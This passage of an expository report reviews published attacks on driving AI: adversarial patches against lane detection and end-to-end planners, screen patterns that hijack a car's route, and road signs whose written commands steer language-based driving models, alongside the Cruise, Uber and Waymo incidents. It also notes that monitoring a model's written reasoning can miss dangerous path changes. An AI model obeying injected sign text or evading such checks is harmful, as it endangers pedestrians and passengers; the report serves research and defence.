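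The most useful recent evidence comes from Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They used a newer version of OpenPilot in a simulator, with the car approaching slower traffic at 80 km/h. Their simulated driver also responded when the car came too close to a lane line. Without any help, every attack ended in an accident. The table shows the share that the driver prevented:

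| Reaction time | Attack on steering | Attack on distance to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 78% | 53% |
| 1.5 s | 56% | 55% |
| 2.0 s | 58% | 55% |
| 2.5 s | 48% | 40% |
| 3.0 s | 53% | 43% |
| 3.5 s | 40% | 42% |

Each figure comes from 120 runs, so small differences between rows may be chance, but reacting to a steering attack within one second clearly helps. Even with a reaction that fast, more than a fifth of the accidents still happened. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, so some of the situations were difficult even without one.

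Researchers studying how quickly drivers take over usually assume the drivers get a warning. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval from the system's request to the driver's first conscious input. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies put the average at about 2.7 seconds. In an attack that steers the car out of its lane, the system may never make a request, so the driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

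Attention affects the rest of the delay. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the traffic situation looked up and switched modes faster after a takeover request. How soon they consciously took control depended more on their spare mental capacity. At Level 3, where drivers may look away from the road, they are therefore unlikely to stop a one-second steering attack. United Nations rules for these systems give drivers at least ten seconds after a request before the car starts to stop by itself.

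### Remote operators and automatic brakes

A remote operator is less able than a driver to react in time, because they cannot feel the wheel move, they see the video with a delay, and they may be responsible for several vehicles. Waymo's remote staff advise vehicles that request help but do not normally steer them, and a vehicle with false lane data may not request help. Operators could do more against an attack on positioning, which takes about half a minute, but only if they learn of the error before the vehicle swerves. They are probably most useful for keeping other vehicles from driving into the same attack.

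Automatic emergency brakes react faster than people, but they detect collisions ahead, and a car that drifts out of its lane may have nothing in front of it until the last moment. In tests by Chen and colleagues, when the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, brakes with their own independent sensor prevented every accident, while brakes that relied on the camera under attack prevented only 19%. Against steering attacks, the independent brakes prevented 41% of accidents, because they sometimes stopped the car before it left its lane.

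Emergency braking can interfere with a driver's attempt to steer back into the lane. In a simulation of attacks that affected both steering and distance, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding emergency braking and a check on unsafe commands lowered this to about 50%, because the simulation gave the brakes priority over the driver, who could otherwise have steered back.

An independent check on steering would address the problem more directly. Sato and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's lane lines with a detailed map or with lidar. A map would also make a steering limit practical, because the car could allow strong steering where the map shows a bend and block it on a straight road. However, a map check requires accurate positioning, which false satellite signals can disrupt.

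### What later tests have repeated

Nobody is publicly known to have repeated these lane attacks from start to finish on a current production car, or the positioning attack on a working robotaxi. Chen and colleagues used newer software but inserted the expected effect of a patch directly into it, so they tested the rescue but assumed the attack would succeed. The Tesla result is for software from 2018, and many newer systems plan directly from camera images without a separate lane-finding step.

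Researchers have repeated parts of the attacks on newer equipment. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), OpenPilot, running on a newer camera unit, mistook strips of light on a miniature road for lane markings and shifted its path towards the oncoming lane. The 2026 tests in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used projected lane lines to cause large steering errors in small research cars. Those cars moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second, relied on a single camera and had no special defences.

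A self-driving car may leave its lane even without an attacker. *LanEvil* (2024) tested OpenPilot in a simulator on roads with ordinary flaws. In 92% of the frames tested, road damage could push the car more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, far enough to reach the line in a narrow local lane.

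## New driving models: attacks that cause crashes and attacks that change the route

The attacks described so far mostly exploit a part with a narrow job, such as finding lane lines or obstacles. Many newer driving models instead use a single neural network that takes in camera images and produces a path for the car. Some also read text and explain their choices in words. In simulation, researchers have made such models choose paths that end in a collision or lead to a destination the attacker chose. Nobody is publicly known to have done either to a full-sized vehicle that such a model was driving.

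### From separate modules to a single model

Engineers call the newer design end-to-end. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) traces it to ALVINN, a small neural network from the late 1980s, and to a 2016 network that turned images from one front camera directly into steering commands.

Recent driving models usually predict where the car should go and leave conventional software to work out the steering and speed. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues reviewed nine open-source driving agents from a public competition in the simulator CARLA. The early agents mostly produced steering, throttle and brake commands. Those from 2022 and 2023 all predicted waypoints, a series of points for the car to drive through, and most used an ordinary controller to follow them.

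Vision-language-action models take written input, such as a navigation instruction, as well as camera images. They produce a path, sometimes with written reasoning. Developers hope that a language model's general knowledge will help a car handle situations too rare to appear in its driving data.

End-to-end driving models remove some of the protection that made stop-sign stickers so ineffective. In the older design, a tracker kept the sign on a list of objects when the detector missed it for a few frames, and a separate planner had to account for every object on the list. An end-to-end model may learn to use earlier frames, but it need not keep such a list, and engineers have set no rule for dropping an object. An error in reading the image can therefore directly affect the planned path.

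A driving system can still have safeguards outside the model. Two of the three agents that Wong and colleagues attacked compare the model's path with the next GPS point on the route, and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. In the simulator, printed patterns designed to stop the car often worked on several agents. When the patterns were designed to steer the car, the controller or a GPS rule sometimes overrode the fooled model. These safeguards protect better against leaving the lane than against a sudden stop, which can still cause a rear-end collision. Earlier research also found that GPS rules can cause errors in ordinary driving.

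### How an attack changes the chosen path

In *Off the Rails* (2026), Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues attacked four generative planners, which choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, which it refines before choosing. The other three planners are versions of GTRS and have between 4,096 and 16,384 candidates. Each planner scores its candidates using the camera images, and the car follows the highest-scoring path without a rule-based check for collisions. Two of the GTRS versions score collision risk, but they learned to do so from the same image data, so one attack can distort all the scores together.

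Suppose the safe path leads a dangerous one by a margin *m*. An attack changes the model's internal description of the scene by an amount Δ, which can move any score by at most *L*Δ, where *L* measures how sensitive the scores are. At best, the attacker lowers the safe score by *L*Δ and raises the dangerous one by the same amount, so the choice can change only if

2LΔ > m.

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a large set of candidate paths is likely to include dangerous ones that score almost as well as the safe one. They also state that a change of this size is enough to make the planner switch paths, but the inequality shows only that a smaller change is not enough. How easily a planner switches therefore has to be measured.

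In one set of tests, slight changes to the pixels of the front camera's image raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 38%, and that of GTRS-DP, the version with the fewest candidates, from 11% to 51%. But an attacker who can alter the camera feed already has access to the car's systems and may have more direct ways to cause a crash.

The other attack was a patch, a printed-looking pattern on the back of a vehicle up to ten metres ahead. The team inserted it into recorded images and did not put it on a real vehicle. The recordings came from NAVSIM, a collection of real driving scenes for testing planners. The table shows collision rates for one driving log, or continuous recording, and for about half of the 136 logs in the test set:

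| Planner | One log, no patch | One log, random patch | One log, attack patch | Many logs, no patch | Many logs, random patch | Many logs, attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

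The results for the single log rest on very little data. Every rate is a multiple of one twelfth, so the log probably supplied about 12 scenes. If so, the rise in DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% means four collisions instead of two, and a random pattern was enough to cause one of the extra two.

The results from many logs are better evidence, and they show clearer differences between the planners. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose tenfold, while GTRS-DP's barely changed. GTRS-Dense has the most candidates but had the lowest collision rate under attack, so the number of candidates alone does not predict how vulnerable a planner is.

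Even these results come from tests that favoured the attacker. The team designed a new patch for each log and tested it on the same scenes, but a real attacker would not have the victim's camera footage in advance. The reported "attack success rate" is also misleading, because it counts any fall in the overall driving score. By that measure, a random patch succeeded in 42% to 55% of logs, although it hardly changed the collision rates.

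### Four seconds without a second look

In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, the car's movements never change the planner's sensor input, although the paper describes the scoring as closed-loop. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the planner receives the sensor data once and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* shows that these scores match closed-loop results better than the usual comparison with a human driver's path does.

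At 50 km/h, a car covers 56 metres in four seconds. In that time, a planner that runs ten times a second would have about 40 chances to return to a safe path, and the driver ahead might move out of the way. In these respects, the test exaggerates the danger. It could also understate the danger because, as *BLUE* (2026) points out, NAVSIM does not capture errors that build up as a car reacts to its own earlier mistakes.

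HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator in which other vehicles react to the car, now makes a better test possible. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses it to evaluate planners trained on NAVSIM. Running the patch attack there would show whether a planner recovers from it.

The collision rates also don't measure how hard the car hits. Suppose the vehicle carrying the patch is 7.5 metres ahead and both are travelling at the same speed. If the attacked car accelerates at 2 m/s² and never brakes, it hits the vehicle ahead at a relative speed of about 20 km/h. People in modern cars would usually survive that, but a cyclist between the two vehicles might not. If the vehicle ahead has stopped, the impact speed could be much higher.

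Bouzidi and colleagues recommend a geometric check on the chosen path before the car follows it, which would restore part of the older design. But the check needs reliable information about obstacles, and the patch might corrupt that information too if it comes from the same camera. Lidar or radar would be more independent. Filtering the camera images is less promising. In a smaller test, smoothing reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under the pixel attack from 44% to 27%, but none of the three filters tried helped the GTRS planners much.

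### Leading a car to another destination

An attacker may want to change a car's route without making it crash. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who drives ahead of a self-driving car with a screen on the back of their vehicle. The screen shows patterns that make the car behind steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear camera records how the car responds, and software changes the pattern if the car starts to leave the attacker's route. At red lights and stop signs, the screen shows no pattern so that the car stops as usual.

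The team tested two driving models in CARLA, the language-based SimLingo and the older image-based TCP. The simulation was closed-loop, so each model kept trying to return to its own route. A hijacking succeeded if the car came within about six metres of the attacker's chosen destination in time:

| Junctions on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
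| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Some attempts failed because the simulator crashed, and others because a traffic light separated the two vehicles or the road was too narrow. Success also fell as the number of junctions rose. The attack succeeded in 10 of 13 attempts over three junctions, which implies a chance of about 92% per junction. At that rate, the attacker would get a car through ten junctions only about 42% of the time. This is a rough projection from few routes, but it suggests that the attack suits a short detour better than a drive across a city.

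On one route, the team varied the weather and light. The car followed the attacker's route to the end in 11 of 14 conditions. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of the failed attacks, and in the third a low sun reflected off the attacker's vehicle and changed the pattern's colours.

The hijacked cars drove smoothly, braking hard less than half as often as unattacked cars on the same routes, partly because they were following a vehicle that kept a steady distance. They ran none of seven red lights but violated two of five stop signs, while unattacked cars violated no stop signs. In both violations, the car stopped behind the attacker but did not stop again at the line. Human drivers often do something similar, so passengers might not notice, but a car that enters a junction this way could still hit someone.

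An image filter meant to weaken such patterns reduced successful hijackings from 13 of 14 to nine of 14 on routes with one junction. But in four of the five failed hijackings, the car still completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route, so the passenger would have ended up very near the attacker's destination.

A GPS check should help more against hijacking, because a hijacked car leaves its route. Wong and colleagues found such a check in TCP, among other agents, but Sun and colleagues hijacked a version of TCP as often as they hijacked SimLingo. They do not report whether their version still had the check.

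### The toy-car test

The physical test used two small hobby cars indoors, with a phone as the attacker's screen. A server ran TCP and sent steering commands over Wi-Fi to the car behind. In the first room, that car steered an average of 20.5° left when the phone showed the left pattern and 13.1° right when it showed the right pattern. It steered almost straight without a pattern. In the second room, the right pattern produced an average steering angle of 10°.

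This shows that a pattern on a real screen can steer a real camera-guided car. It was not a hijacking, because the car was instructed to go straight and had no destination, and the phone showed the patterns in a fixed order instead of responding to the car's movements. The test had no junctions, traffic or pedestrians, and the car was too light and slow to hurt anyone.

### Harm without a collision

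An attack that changes the route can harm a passenger even if the car drives perfectly. Sun and colleagues give the examples of someone in a robotaxi in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash, and a politically sensitive passenger. In such cases, people waiting at the destination would cause the injury. The car's weight and speed matter little, and automatic emergency brakes don't help because there is no collision to prevent. A detour could also delay someone on the way to hospital.

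A human taxi driver would probably question a series of wrong turns. A robotaxi passenger looking at a phone may not notice them, and one who does may assume that the car is avoiding traffic. Passengers can usually ask a robotaxi to pull over, but the attacker may want the car to stop on an empty street behind the attacker's vehicle.

However, robbers have simpler methods than rerouting the car. A robotaxi will generally stop for a person standing in front of it, and in San Francisco in 2024 two men used this to harass a woman travelling alone. Rerouting requires a second vehicle, a screen and knowledge of the driving model, but it takes the victim to a secluded place and gives them no reason to call for help until they arrive.

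The operator has a good chance of detecting an attack that changes the route, because it knows where the passenger asked to go. Software could raise an alarm when a car takes several turns that neither its route nor a road closure explains. A detour of several minutes also gives a remote operator time to act, unlike a steering attack that lasts one second.

### Signs that give orders

Driving models that can read signs can also follow commands that an attacker has written on them. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed such signs in view of language-based systems. One was DriveLM, in which a language model answers a series of questions about six camera images and then a question about what the car should do. The team ran it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and with the smaller open model InternVL2.5.

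The attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, such as an instruction to proceed when people were crossing. On the images used to design the signs, it did so 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL. The table shows the results on new street images and on photographs from a small robot car with an obstacle directly ahead:

| Test | Model | Wanted answer without the sign | Wanted answer with the sign |
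|---|---|---|---|
| New street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| New street images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the wrong answer on a third of the street images even without a sign, so the attack raised that share by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on GPT-4o to its better ability to read text. Newer models that read better could therefore be easier to command with signs, unless their developers also train them to ignore such text.

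In one example, GPT-4o recommended moving forward because of the sign, even though its answer included a warning that this could cause a collision. Two signs with plain instructions to go failed on DriveLM, but one worked after the team changed its colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, which could make the attack less obvious to some passers-by.

These percentages measure the models' answers rather than crashes. The team judged the robot-car attack on photographs, and its only closed-loop test involved a simulated drone. The drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but it landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

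The harm a car could do would depend heavily on its speed when it followed the sign. A car that starts from rest at a crossing and accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches about 16 km/h after five metres. Few adults hit at that speed die, though the car could still run over someone who falls. If the same sign made a car travelling at 50 km/h drive through the crossing without slowing, the car could hit a pedestrian at full speed.

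A car cannot ignore all writing, because it has to obey temporary signs at roadworks. But its software could prevent text from ever overriding another sensor's report of an obstacle. Text that contains no instruction may also do harm. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies writing in a scene that makes a robot's language model reason for too long. A car that waited for the model's answer would start braking later.

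### What carries over to vehicles in service

Companies use end-to-end driving models. Tesla, for example, began moving its driver assistance to one in 2024. But Wong and colleagues know of no deployed vehicle that uses the agents they attacked. Waymo's MotionDiffuser is a research model that predicts how other road users will move, though Bouzidi and colleagues cite it as a sign that generative planners have reached commercial systems.

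An outsider would have trouble transferring the patterns to a company's private model. In tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, attacks designed for one family of planners had almost no effect on another, and only some effect within the same family. Sun and colleagues had more success, but only between versions of TCP that shared the same kind of image network. Written commands are easier to transfer because any model that handles the language can process them. The attacker needs only to query a similar model, without knowing its inner workings.

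*ReasonBreak* is the closest test to an industrial system. It used Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models in a closed-loop simulator. The attack garbled the spelling, capitals or word order of the text input, as a poor speech-recognition system might, and left the camera images unchanged. This pushed the car measurably off its normal path in up to 72% of cases and increased collisions. A simple rule-based filter removed much of the problem. The attack assumed access to the text that reaches the model, so the test provides little evidence about attacks using roadside signs.

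The same tests cast doubt on whether engineers can use a language-based model's written reasoning as a safeguard. Sometimes the reasoning changed but the path didn't. In other cases the path changed a great deal while the reasoning hardly changed, so a monitor that checks only the reasoning could miss a dangerous manoeuvre.

A test on a full-sized car can still be unrealistic. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran path-predicting models on a moving Audi Q8, and their attack shifted the end of the predicted path by up to about eight metres. But the predictions were not used to control the car, and the attack altered the software's internal data on positions and speeds rather than the camera images.

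The published success rates are therefore a poor estimate of the danger from any car now on the road. Such a car is more likely to share the weaknesses behind those rates than to match the rates themselves, especially if it relies on cameras and has no independent check on its path. A robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map has more ways to catch the model's error, provided its software lets the lidar and map data override the model.

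## The Cruise collision of 2023 and the harm driving AI does without an attacker

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped on top of her, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, and nobody had attacked the taxi's software.

Most of the detail comes from a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024). The filing contains two documents that Cruise commissioned, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and disputed some of their conclusions.

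### Before the impact

At about 9.29 pm, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated across the junction towards a crossing on the far side. A woman stepped onto that crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her:

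| Time | Event | Cruise car's speed | What the software concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps onto the crossing | 9 km/h | She will leave the lane before the car arrives |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 22 km/h | The lane is clear |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h | Neither she nor the Nissan will enter the lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands 6.6 m ahead of the Cruise car | 30 km/h | Tracking of her is intermittent |
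| −0.25 s | The software orders braking and steering | 31 km/h | Something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her | 30 km/h | The impact is on the car's side |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 km/h | This is not an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 12 km/h | No person is being tracked under the car |
| 5.8 s | The wheel speeds no longer match | Slowing | The car has a fault and must stop |
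| 8.8 s | The car stops for good | 0 km/h | – |

The software correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear the car's lane. But Koopman points out that the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in that lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone on a crossing. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route, not with each other.

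Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if the software had ordered braking as she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 4.8 of the 6.6 metres available to stop. That leaves about 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond and almost no time for the software to decide. By the same calculation, an order given a quarter of a second later would have reduced the impact speed to about 19 km/h. The actual order came about half a second after she landed and slowed the car by less than 1 km/h.

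Exponent nevertheless states in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because that reaction would have come two seconds before the deadline. Its comparison with human drivers is more convincing, because Exponent allows a driver two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than one second to brake, so most people would probably have hit her too.

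### After the impact

The Cruise car remained stationary for about a twentieth of a second before driving on. Exponent concedes that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The car's software chose its response to a collision from the kind of object and the side of the car it hit. A frontal impact with a person should have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so its failure to identify the woman reliably did not affect the response. But she was so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly inferred a side impact. It therefore chose a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane.

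The car was already in the outermost lane, but a second error, a mislabelled lane edge in its map, led the software to reject that position and look for another. The car's left camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the manoeuvre. The software detected her legs briefly but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because her body was holding back a wheel, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

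At 12 km/h, the car had about a sixth of the kinetic energy it had at the first impact. The usual curves relating speed to injury risk do not apply to the dragging, because they describe people hit by the front of a vehicle, not people trapped underneath one. The woman survived with severe injuries. No public analysis separates the injuries caused by the Nissan, the first impact and the dragging, but Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made them much worse.

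The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, which Koopman stresses is not necessarily the state with the lowest risk. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and could see and hear what had happened. If the car had waited briefly for their approval before pulling over, the dragging might have been prevented. Waiting is riskier on a fast road, but on this street the Nissan had already stopped alongside.

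### What this adds to the study of attacks

Tests of attacks on driving AI usually treat a collision as the final outcome. The Cruise case shows that this can understate the harm, because after a collision the software still has to decide whether to move, using whatever information it has left after the attack. If an attack hides a pedestrian from a lidar until the moment of impact, the vehicle may have no reliable record of where the person was. The Cruise car's software erred for a similar reason. Nobody is publicly known to have tested what a driverless vehicle does after such an attack.

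Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the Cruise collision. Every part worked roughly as specified, but the design did not cover a person under the car. If an attacker triggered a safety manoeuvre, a check for software faults might not reveal the problem, because the manoeuvre would work as designed.

After any impact, a driverless vehicle should stay still until an independent sensor or a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath. This defence would work whether an attacker or an awkward camera angle caused the vehicle's error.

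### What happened to Cruise

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave as the main reasons that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise staff played or tried to play a full video, but connection problems interfered with several of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud to the DMV.

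In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. According to NHTSA, Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for incomplete crash reports. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports a further $112,500 fine from California's utilities commission. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. When NHTSA closed its investigation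 a month later, none of Cruise's driving software was operating on public roads.

The criminal case also affects how far the company's own account can be trusted. In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees meant to mislead regulators, but later that year Cruise accepted responsibility for filing a false record with the intent to influence the investigation. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, had noted that the firm's clients included General Motors and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The times and speeds are more reliable because they come from recorded data, though Cruise supplied those data too.

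Investigators would depend on the operator in the same way after an attack. The vehicle's logs may be the only way to tell deliberate interference from an ordinary fault, and the operator might have reasons to prefer one explanation.

### The death in Tempe

Five years earlier, an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main software failure in that crash came before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when it was travelling at about 70 km/h. The car was then more than 100 metres away and would have needed about 27 metres to stop if it braked at 7 m/s².

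The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a built-in one-second delay held back hard braking. Uber had added the delay to avoid sudden reactions to false alarms. The car hit her at 63 km/h. At that speed, the risk curves used earlier give a risk of death of about 35% to 60%.

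Uber's car had a safety driver, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety culture. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020, the company announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora, the truck developer.

An attack that hid an obstacle for as long as the one-second delay in Tempe could have caused much the same collision. The human supervisor in Tempe did not make up for the delay, and the car in San Francisco had no supervisor on board.

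### Waymo and the freeways

In 2026, driving AI put road workers at risk without any attacker when Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway sections closed for construction. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), a passenger described a car driving through cones and swerving around trucks.

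In June, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles the Cruise pullover, since a car moving away from one danger created another. Waymo updated the software and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July.

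The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo approached two police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to protect a maintenance crew. Adelson (2026) writes in *איבדו שליטה* (Hebrew for "they lost control") that the car tried to pass them twice and that the officers had to manoeuvre to block it. A widely shared video of the encounter had probably been altered, so it is poor evidence of the car's speed.

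On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV reasoned that construction zones contain workers, vehicles and equipment, and that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to correct them after incidents in May.

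This is a judgement about exposure, and the risk curves support it. On all three curves, a pedestrian struck at 105 km/h has a more than 90% risk of death. If a regulator waited for an injury before acting, that injury would probably be fatal.

The order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on city streets continued. The pause was still in force on 20 November, according to *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026). California will lift its restriction once Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

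Three cars entering the same closure suggest a shared weakness, because independent drivers rarely make the same unusual mistake. The problem also returned after a recall, which shows how hard it is to confirm that a repair has worked. An operator that patched its software against an attack would face the same difficulty, and the attacker would be looking for whatever the patch had missed.

### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

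None of this shows that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers on average, and the published evidence suggests that Waymo's, at least, are safer on city streets. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had a 92% lower rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians, an 82% lower rate for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and a 96% lower rate for crashes between vehicles at junctions.

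Robotaxis had crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death 85% less often than human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. At the human rate, there would have been about 13 over that distance, and the robotaxis had about two.

Critics point out that the researchers worked for Waymo. The human crash rate is also an estimate, because people do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. This difference matters less for serious injuries, nearly all of which are reported. Critics also object that average human driving includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. An alert driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but the average is the right comparison if robotaxis replace a typical mix of trips.

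The study provides little evidence about deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving over the study's 56.7 million miles would produce fewer than one. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles, but even over that distance an average human driver would have roughly a 9% chance of causing no deaths. The comparison also left out freeways, so it cannot address the DMV's concern about them.

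A good average safety record can also hide a serious defect. Quinn Emanuel's report describes the October collision as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. According to Koopman, the chief executive cited Cruise's overall safety record when the company decided to keep the fleet running after the collision. That record may have been accurate, but every car in the fleet could still have dragged someone in the same way.

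### How many attacks would cancel the gain?

Crash statistics cannot predict attacks, but they can show how much harm attacks would have to do before robotaxis lost their advantage. Let *h* be the rate of serious-injury crashes with human drivers, *r* the rate with robotaxis when nobody attacks them, and *s* the average number of serious-injury crashes that a successful attack causes. The gain disappears when the number of successful attacks per million miles, *a*, reaches

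a = (h − r)/s.

Suppose that human drivers have 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 85% fewer, or about 0.035. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would then avoid about 39 such crashes. If one successful attack in ten causes a serious-injury crash, attackers would have to succeed about 390 times a year, more than once a day, to cancel the gain.

An attack on the whole fleet changes the result. If the fleet has 4,000 vehicles on the road when the attack begins, 39 crashes amount to about 1% of them. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the study's confidence interval:

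| Reduction in serious-injury crashes | Crashes avoided a year | Separate attacks needed a year | Share of fleet that must crash in one yearly attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 18 | 180 | 0.4% |
| 85% | 39 | 390 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 46 | 455 | 1.1% |

Sticker and laser attacks on one car at a time are therefore very unlikely to outweigh a safety gain of this size. A single remote takeover of the fleet could, even if nearly all the vehicles stopped safely. If such an attack happened only once in ten years, about 10% of the fleet would have to crash to outweigh the gain.

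The calculation treats all serious-injury crashes alike, which probably favours the robotaxis, because an attacker who chose the place and time could injure several people in each crash. Deaths need a separate calculation. At the average US rate, driving 200 million miles a year would involve about 2.4 deaths. Even if robotaxis prevented 80% of them, attacks that killed two people a year would cancel that benefit.

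An attack, like a collision, could also do harm if the response takes a safe fleet off the road. If regulators grounded this fleet for six months and all of its passengers switched to human-driven cars, there would be about 20 more serious-injury crashes. The real number would be lower, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home.

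## Stopped in live traffic: traffic cones in Denver and a fleet failure in Wuhan

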